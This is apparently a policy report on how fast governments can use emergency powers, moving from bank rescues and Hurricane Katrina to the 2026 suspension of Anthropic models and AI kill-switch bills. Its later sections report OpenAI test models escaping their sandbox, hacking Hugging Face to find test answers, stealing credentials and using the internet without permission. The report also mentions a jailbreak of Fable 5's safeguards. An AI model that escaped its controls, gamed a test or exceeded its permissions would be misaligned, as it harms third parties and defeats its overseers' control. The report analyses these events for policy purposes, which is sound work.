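4. The Treasury secretary determines that the cheapest option would seriously harm the economy or financial stability.

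The FDIC and Federal Reserve boards voted unanimously for the systemic risk exception, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it. Lichtenberg (2023) reported the decision at 6:41 on Sunday evening in *'Systemic risk exception' invoked to fully protect all Silicon Valley Bank depositors*. In their joint statement, the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) promised depositors access to all their money from Monday morning. They also used the exception for Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that Sunday.

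Either board or the Treasury secretary could have blocked the rescue, but all three of these veto players wanted to stop the panic before banks opened on Monday. They also knew exactly whose votes they needed, and nobody had to design a procedure over the weekend.

The slowest check required by law, a GAO review of each use of the exception, comes after the rescue. GAO's report on the 2023 decision came out in January 2025. GAO found that the decision had probably helped prevent further instability, since financial conditions worsened sharply after the failures but had mostly stabilized by the end of March 2023. The Federal Reserve opened a new lending program the same Sunday as the decision, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from protecting depositors. Critics of such rescues worry that large depositors will stop caring whether their bank is safe.

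### Powers can shrink between crises

The Federal Reserve could not repeat the AIG loan today. In 2010 Congress limited emergency lending under section 13(3) to programs open to many borrowers, excluded insolvent firms and required the Treasury secretary's approval in advance. It also limited the FDIC's systemic risk exception to banks that have already failed. In 2008 the FDIC had used that exception to guarantee new debt issued by banks that were still open.

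When Congress narrowed the emergency lending power in 2010, it also created a separate procedure for winding up large financial companies that aren't banks, which officials could use if they faced another AIG. The narrower lending power still worked quickly in March 2023, because the new program was open to banks in general. But a plan written in 2009 from the precedents of 2008 would have been out of date within about a year. Voters and legislators tend to scrutinize an emergency power most closely just after officials have used it, and they may well decide that it went too far.

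### Who could send help to New Orleans?

When Hurricane Katrina hit Louisiana and Mississippi on 29 August 2005, the federal government already had the power to send help quickly. Under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law, federal agencies normally wait for a state to ask. Government Executive's *DHS failed to use catastrophe response plan in Katrina's wake* (2005) reports that for the worst disasters, the Catastrophic Incident Annex to the government's response plan let agencies send medical teams, rescuers, food and water without a request. Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, declared Katrina an "incident of national significance" on 30 August but never invoked the annex.

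Chertoff's department later said it had thought the annex applied only to disasters that come with little or no notice. *A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of a House committee, rejected that interpretation. Under the plan, a catastrophe *may* come without warning, which does not rule out a hurricane forecast days ahead. The committee thought Chertoff should have begun using his powers on the Saturday, two days before landfall.

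Without clear instructions, officials decided for themselves whether to act before the paperwork was done. On 1 September Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency director, emailed the federal coordinator in Mississippi, Bill Carwile, that he was sending water and ice but wasn't sure he had a formal mission. Carwile, who had worked with him through Florida's hurricanes the year before, told him he was doing the right thing and promised to fix the paperwork later. In Louisiana, state and local officials asked for supplies on conference calls and never received some of them, because staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) were waiting for written requests.

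Nobody knows how much time the annex would have saved. Federal teams on the ground did not start planning the evacuation of the flooded city until Tuesday evening, and large numbers of buses and boats arrived on Thursday. An order on Saturday to prepare for the worst might have brought them a day or two sooner. But some of the delay had nothing to do with legal powers. The White House, for example, spent 11 hours treating a FEMA official's eyewitness report of a broken levee as unconfirmed.

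In its chapter on the military, the House committee found that the annex as written would have delayed active-duty troops even if Chertoff had invoked it, because planners had never settled whether to rely on local responders for the first 48 to 72 hours. A Louisiana official had told the committee, by contrast, that the annex would have brought federal troops days earlier.

### Who would command the troops?

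State governors normally command the National Guard, and the president commands active-duty forces. Guard troops under a governor can make arrests. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars active-duty soldiers from enforcing the law, unless the president uses an exception such as the Insurrection Act. Kathleen Blanco, Louisiana's governor, wanted federal troops but feared that putting her Guard under federal command would take away its power to make arrests.

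*Military Operations*, a chapter of a Senate committee's 2006 report, follows the dispute almost hour by hour:

| Time in 2005 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 29 August, afternoon | Blanco asks President Bush for "everything you've got" |
| Wednesday 31 August, 2:30 p.m. | Blanco tells Bush she wants help but not federal control |
| Wednesday 31 August, 8:40 p.m. | The Army puts two divisions on high alert |
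| Friday 2 September, late morning | Bush raises federal command of the Guard, and Blanco refuses |
| Friday 2 September, 11:32 p.m. | The White House faxes Blanco a proposal for a single commander |
| Saturday 3 September, 8:56 a.m. | Blanco rejects the proposal |
| Saturday 3 September, 11 a.m. | Bush announces that he is sending 7,200 active-duty troops |

Under the faxed proposal, General Russel Honoré, who already led the active-duty forces, would also have led Louisiana's Guard. He would have answered to Bush for the active-duty forces and to Blanco for the Guard. The House committee concluded that the Guard would have stayed under Blanco's authority. But according to the Senate chapter, federal orders would have prevailed in a conflict, which makes her refusal easier to understand.

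The White House and the governor's office both deny that the argument delayed the troops. The Senate committee could not check this, because the White House refused to let it interview staff. The denials are harder to believe because General Richard Myers, the country's top military officer, told the committee that the command structure had to be in place before a large force deployed. Active-duty units were ready to go on Friday and got their orders on Saturday, so waiting for Blanco's answer could explain about a day of delay.

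Most of the earlier wait happened instead because commanders didn't think they needed the troops. Honoré wrote on Thursday that officers should "push back" on the request because 24,000 Guard troops would soon be there. Other states had sent more than 30,000 by the weekend.

Bush eventually sent the active-duty troops with the two commands still separate, and the troops searched houses and cleared debris without making arrests. Any time spent waiting for agreement on a single commander was therefore unnecessary. William Lokey, FEMA's coordinator in Louisiana, had suggested that the government "federalize" the response, but later told investigators he didn't know exactly what he had meant.

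The Defense Department handled other legal formalities without stopping work. *A Failure of Initiative* quotes a senior department official as saying that its staff wrote the requests FEMA was supposed to make, and that FEMA then sent them back as its own. On 5 September, the defense secretary approved seven such requests, worth an estimated $805 million. Troops were already carrying out many of them.

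Congress later removed some of the doubt. In 2006 it made clear that FEMA could send help without a state's request when lives were at stake. In 2011 it made a shared commander, appointed with the governor's consent, the usual arrangement. Congress had also widened the president's power to use troops after disasters in 2006, but it repealed that change in 2008 after governors objected.

### How emergency laws limit themselves

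A legislature that grants emergency powers in advance risks that officials will use them too readily or keep them too long. To limit that risk, it can define legal triggers (the conditions for using a power), set an expiry date, and require a later vote. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 and Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 combine these limits very differently.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
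|---|---|---|
| What starts the powers | The president declares an emergency and names the powers to be used | Ministers conclude that a serious emergency needs urgent action and that existing law is too slow or too weak |
| When they expire | After one year, unless the president renews them | After 30 days, though ministers can make new regulations |
| What the legislature can do | Vote to end the emergency, subject to a presidential veto | Approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, or they lapse |

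The US National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. Declaring one gives the president access to powers in well over a hundred other statutes. Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023), both chambers treat the vote as optional.

Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down that procedure in 1983, so Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. In 2019, Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. PolicyRisk (2026) counts about 43 emergencies still in force. Roy's bill, the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would require Congress to approve them.

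The American and British governments can both use emergency powers before the legislature votes, so these votes don't slow the first response. An American emergency can continue for as long as presidents keep renewing it unless Congress ends it, while British emergency regulations expire within days unless Parliament approves them.

A strict trigger is more likely to cause delay, because officials have to decide whether the facts satisfy it. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* explains that British emergency regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, but ministers are meant to use them only when there is no time to pass a law. In March 2020 Jacob Rees-Mogg, the leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the government had known about the coronavirus too early for it to meet this test. The US Department of Homeland Security had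 made much the same argument about Hurricane Katrina.

Legal doubt probably delayed Britain's response only slightly, because Parliament passed a separate Coronavirus Act in six days and the health secretary already had the power to order a lockdown. But the new act had weaker checks than the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Alexandra Sinclair, writing for the Legal Action Group, warned that a long recess could postpone the new act's six-monthly review, whereas the 2004 act provides for recalling Parliament.

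Whether a law concerns floods or AI systems, a legislature that wants a fast response could therefore keep the trigger for emergency powers broad and rely on early expiry and a compulsory vote as checks. The risk of this approach is greatest in the first few days, when officials may do things that no vote can reverse. Under the British act, anything they have done under emergency regulations remains valid after the regulations lapse.

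## What could governments lawfully do about a dangerous AI system today?

On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export law to restrict two AI models, and their developer switched them off worldwide within hours. The Commerce Department relied on export law because Congress had never passed a law for taking a dangerous model offline. Other governments would often have to rely on laws written for other purposes too. Many of the powers that could be used on an AI system today come from laws about trade, computer crime, online content or natural disasters, and officials might have to work out during a crisis what those laws allow.

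### A license requirement by letter

The developer was Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, and the two models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The law was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department often restricts exports by publishing a rule for everyone. It can act against a single company much faster with an "is informed" letter:

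1. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control office, identify an item that the export regulations cover. They also identify a risk, such as the item reaching a foreign military intelligence service.
2. BIS informs the company by letter that it needs a license for certain exports of that item. It doesn't have to propose a rule, invite comments or publish the letter.
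3. The requirement applies at once. A company that willfully exports without a license after that commits a crime.
4. The company stops exporting or applies for a license. The department can later narrow the requirement or withdraw it.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The June letter was far broader, requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere could access the models. That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country.

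Only Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, whereas the exception that rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors needed the agreement of two boards and the Treasury secretary. Few ways of authorizing action would be faster than the letter, but the Commerce Department may not have had the power it used.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

When a customer uses a model over the internet, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on the developer's servers, and only questions and answers are sent. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out.

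In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Many lawyers read the bill as a sign that the Commerce Department doesn't yet have that power, but the bill doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The first lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. But the regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify one. The second ground concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for a rule that also covered Canadians.

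The government's argument is stronger if it focuses on what the models produce. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the definition of "technology" arguably covers some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack. To justify banning all foreign access on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote three days after the letter, before its grounds were known.

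A court may never decide whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. But the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. The department also lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, which gives a judge less reason to rule.

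### What an export control can't stop

Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. The letter didn't require it to cut off Americans. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A company that can check nationality could respond to another such letter by cutting off only foreign users.

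That would be enough to keep a hacking tool from foreign spies, but it would do little about a model that is dangerous whoever uses it, or one attacking other computers from inside its developer's own network. The export regulations also generally exclude anything already published, so they would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions, but only to deal with a threat that comes at least largely from abroad, so officials would need another power to act against a dangerous system run by Americans in the United States. The Communications Act lets the president close or take over communications facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress wrote that power long before the internet, and a company could argue that Congress didn't mean it to cover data centers.

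The FBI could also ask a judge for a warrant. In 2021 a federal court in Texas let it delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned servers without asking the owners first. That precedent would be useful if an AI agent copied itself onto other people's machines and investigators could find the copies.

### Voluntary review, with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. A developer can give the government access to a model before release, and officials then have up to 30 days to examine it for dangerous cyber capabilities and other threats to national security. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

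*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether a participating developer could still share a model with a foreign government.

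Developers have reason to treat the scheme as compulsory. HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes staying out risky. In June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next models first to a small group of approved partners. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

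Reviewing a model before release can save time if it later causes trouble, because officials will already know something about it. But they may still not find the problem early. Anthropic gave the government a preview of Fable 5, and the dispute over its safeguards still began days after the public release.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate accord with the White House. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

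The companies have since promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. These promises are also voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### How soon must a company report an incident?

These powers are of little use if officials don't know that something has gone wrong. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the largest models to report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines.

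| Law or code | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
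| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's 15 days would be too long for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which spread in a weekend.

The reporting thresholds may matter more than the deadlines. In California, a company must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic" risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). Even if nobody is hurt, it must report a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's definition largely follows California's.

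Under California's act, a developer would have no duty to report the theft of model weights until somebody got hurt, even if the model was one of the most capable in the world. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably also fall below the act's reporting threshold, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the act describes. But the breach would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code.

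In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Exclusive: Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the department processed none of them and that the model had not hacked the department's systems. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Nobody was hurt, so California's act almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report either incident.

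The model filed its first visa application in May. Anthropic discovered the incidents at least four months later, in late September, and told the State Department within about two weeks, on 8 October. A 24-hour reporting deadline would have removed most of the reporting delay but would not have sped up detection, because these deadlines start when a company learns of the problem.

The task force responded on 9 October by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders said this was "not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues point out, did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The task force also set no minimum size for an incident, so officials could receive many trivial reports if companies took the demand literally.

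Congress could also remove the state deadlines. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

The EU comes closest to having a law for dealing with a dangerous AI system. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also demand documents and test the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

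The Commission decides, so the member states don't have to vote on each case. But the procedure suits a regulatory dispute better than an emergency. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the company, and it has to let the company answer its preliminary findings before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or change the fine. The act sets no deadline for any of these steps in a crisis.

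Britain has no equivalent law. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers and can't block a release. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to make internet providers block a service that breaks the Online Safety Act, but Parliament wrote that act for illegal and harmful content. In an emergency, ministers could make regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act to ban an activity or seize property such as servers. The act's strict test for using these powers might be easier to meet than it was in March 2020, because there is no specific AI law to rely on instead.

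The UK and the EU also can't directly switch off a model running in an American data center. Either could block access at home, which would protect people there from misuse of a publicly available service. To stop an AI system attacking from servers in Virginia, they would have to persuade the US government or the company.

China added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan in February 2025. The plan grades emergencies by severity, and local governments pass the worst ones up to the central government, so an AI incident would at least fall under an existing chain of command. But adding AI incidents to the plan doesn't settle which systems officials would shut down or on what evidence.

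Chinese regulators also have more definite powers. Under rules from 2023, they can order a company to suspend a public generative AI service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. Chinese officials could therefore learn of an AI-driven cyberattack days before the EU code required a report. However, nobody outside the government can easily check whether companies meet these deadlines, and a company that must report within an hour may not yet know what happened.

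### American proposals

None of the proposals below was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Who decides | Evidence | When the government steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, not law | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | The system can cause catastrophic harm | In an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill, not law | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Tests by independent organizations | When a model appears dangerous |
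| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, not law | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Tests by independent organizations | Before each advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not law | Commerce secretary | Tests by government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal or public use, and in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft | Draft, not law | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | After the court rules |

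Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the secretary of homeland security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a slowdown or shutdown. Neither could veto the order, because the bill would require only that they be consulted.

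The bill would also require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. This would make an order faster to carry out as well as to authorize. In June, Anthropic could cut off all its users but not foreigners alone, so its domestic customers lost access too. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Officials might then spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about those points, as they did about the catastrophe annex during Hurricane Katrina.

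The other three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, since it would set no binding federal safety standards. Without them, the regulator might have to argue from scratch that a particular model is too dangerous.

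The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before an advanced model's release. That would move the hardest decision to a time when nobody is in a hurry. But a model can cause trouble before release, as the model that applied for visas did while still in testing.

The SAFE AI Act would deal with this by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three, but say its biggest problem is time. Almost as soon as it became law, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the secretary would lack most of the testing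 meant to show which models to halt.

Under these bills, a company could normally challenge an order in court after receiving it, unless Congress provided otherwise. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would instead require the government to show a judge that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. This would guard against orders based on a grudge or a misunderstanding, which Anthropic has reason to worry about. But the draft sets a higher bar than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did in June, when he argued for a power to block models that outside assessors found to pose "unacceptable risks".

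A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, before the other side has answered, and the order can last up to 14 days without an extension. Most of the delay in getting one would probably come from having to prove that harm is imminent. Investigators who know that a thief has stolen a model's weights, but not what the thief plans to do with them, might have to wait for that proof while copies of the weights spread.

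Congress has been slow to act on any of this. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

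## How quickly have governments acted in AI incidents and rehearsals?

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, about a day after the White House heard of the problem that prompted it. A month later, OpenAI models broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI didn't realize its models were responsible until a week after the attack ended. These two incidents are probably the best evidence so far of how the US government responds when an AI system causes alarm. Much of it comes from anonymous officials and from companies protecting their reputations, so the reported times are more reliable than the reported motives.

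### A day from warning to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop customers from using it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model that week, found a "jailbreak", or way of getting past the safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models, and he did that day.

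Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives a slightly different version, in which Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials already had an informal way of collecting warnings. Otherwise, Jassy happened to bring up the jailbreak, and the government was lucky to hear about it so soon.

By Friday morning the news had reached Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. She discussed it with Bessent, Sean Cairncross (the national cyber director) and other senior officials, who then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials told Politico he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic calls this "absolutely false". A person close to the company says officials first asked for him at about noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. Three calls followed.

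| Stage | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Amazon researchers find the jailbreak | At most two days after the release |
| Escalation | Jassy tells White House officials, then Bessent | Part of Thursday 11 June |
| Working out what is happening | The National Security Agency (NSA) looks at Amazon's findings | About a day at most, alongside other stages |
| Coordination | Senior officials meet, then hold three calls with Amodei | Friday morning to late afternoon |
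| Authorization | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signs the letter | Arrives at 5:21 p.m. on Friday |
| Execution | Anthropic takes both models offline | Less than five hours, by 10 p.m. |

The matter escalated quickly because the head of Amazon could speak directly to Treasury Secretary Bessent, who could raise it with the president's closest aides. A graduate student who found the same jailbreak would have had to convince many more people.

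Coordination was also quick, although officials from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several White House offices took part. Politico reports no disagreement among them, and agencies that agree have little to bargain over. It names no participants from the State Department, even though the order cut off users in every foreign country. Consulting the department might have added hours, but its officials might also have warned how allies would react.

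### Ninety minutes or several hours?

The two sides disagree about how much opportunity Anthropic had to avoid the order. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials said they had urged the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and fix the problem with the government's help. Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

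A person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging, only a 90-minute deadline to take the models down, with no details of the threat. One of Herrera and Nolan's sources also describes a 90-minute deadline, and says the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable 5 a national security threat.

Part of this disagreement may be only about emphasis. If Amodei was on the phone by 1:15 p.m., about four hours passed before the letter arrived. Officials could have spent some of that time arguing with him and then set a deadline. If the deadline ran out exactly when the letter came, they would have set it at 3:51 p.m., but nobody has published the actual time.

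It is harder to tell whether officials offered to work with Anthropic. Three officials say they did and one person close to the company says they didn't, all speaking anonymously. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, mentions neither an offer nor a deadline. In it, Anthropic does complain that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no specific details. This complaint is easier to believe because Anthropic made it publicly and the government could have disproved it by releasing a document.

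Amodei's request for more information was reasonable if he had seen nothing in writing. But officials who believed the public already had a dangerous tool would have heard it as stalling. They could have shortened the argument by sending Anthropic the evidence on Thursday night.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic argues that this hardly mattered. In a statement, the company said the technique worked only in narrow circumstances and found a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock all of the model's hacking abilities.

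Officials told Politico that the NSA's check had given them "proof". Three people familiar with the government's thinking said that other companies had also raised concerns. One of the three said that Anthropic's real mistake was to dismiss the problem as isolated. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also disputed that the jailbreak was trivial.

The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both examined Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to Anthropic says the US government raised no objection. Officials then changed their minds within about a day. A single new finding can justify that, but only if it reveals something the earlier tests missed. The government has not publicly explained what that was, though the NSA may know things about hacking that it can't publish.

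### Eighteen days to reverse the order

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. By Thursday the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

The US government allowed a partial release on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, and MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was initially cleared only for American organizations. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government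 standoff*.

The order took about a day to impose and 18 days to lift. Imposing it only required officials to decide that the risk was too high. Before lifting it, they had to agree with Anthropic on what would make the model safe enough, and they had no standard to start from. Many security experts think every current model can be jailbroken in some way, so a demand for perfect safeguards could have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely.

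A suspension is therefore harder to reverse than it looks, even when lifting it requires no law or vote. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that customers who fear sudden interruptions may switch to Chinese models, and notes that shares in one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the June order. That rise is weak evidence that customers left, but the worry is plausible for a hospital or bank that has built its software around one model. In August, senators were still asking the administration which agencies were responsible for which decisions, CyberScoop reported.

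### Had officials already made up their minds?

The government was unusually ready to act against Anthropic that week. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved access to Mythos for 111 organizations, many of them foreign. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off a telecommunications company soon after officials asked.

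Officials were also under pressure to move faster. In May, Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026) reported that four officials and five industry representatives feared Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough on AI models that could hack. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, had complained to Bessent about the speed of the government's response. Cairncross and Bessent were two of the main people on the calls with Amodei a few weeks later.

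Some officials were also openly hostile to Anthropic. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of using fear to get regulations that suited it. In March, the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks insisted that these feuds had nothing to do with the June order, but he would probably have denied a link even if there was one.

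Hostility may not have been the main cause, because the White House also restrained a company it got on with much better. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic was treated more harshly, with a letter threatening criminal penalties, but that could be because OpenAI agreed and Anthropic didn't, rather than because of a grudge. Earlier concern about Mythos probably explains why the government could act within a day, and bad relations probably made it less patient in the last few hours.

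Counting from Jassy's call makes the government look faster than it was, because the NSA had been giving warnings since before 9 June. Counted from those warnings, the delay was at least three days and perhaps several weeks. Officials had done much of their arguing before the call. They would probably have needed longer if the company had been unfamiliar or if no agency had already been worried about the danger.

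### An attack that its maker didn't notice

The July incident involved a model that the public couldn't use. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, inside an environment meant to keep them off the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models got out and searched for the answers to the test, which they inferred might be stored at Hugging Face.

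OpenAI says in its August technical report that the models reached the internet on 8 July. Other accounts give 9 July, and time zones may explain the difference. The first action that Hugging Face could reconstruct took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, according to a passage of its timeline quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It was still the evening of 8 July in San Francisco.

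The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. In less than 13 hours, the models went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, noted in a letter to OpenAI that about 700 copies of the models took part, working as agents.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, using AI to sort through its security alerts. It then needed to work out what more than 17,000 recorded actions had done. Its staff first tried commercial American models, but the safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models included Fable 5's product line. Officials had thought Fable's safeguards too weak in June, but in July the safeguards hindered Hugging Face's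 investigation. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and says it then did in hours what would usually take days.

OpenAI took much longer to notice. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July.) On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to signs that models had broken out of their test environment. On 20 July, they found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files the models had left behind. Hugging Face said it had already replaced some of them because of the attack, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same incident.

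OpenAI (2026), announcing this on 21 July, said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate, but the discovery came six days after the attack had ended. There had also been earlier signs:

| Possible first warning | Date in 2026 | Days until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents start leaving one another messages on an internal system | 12 May | 69 |
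| An internal team sees an agent using the internet without permission | About 26 May | 55 |
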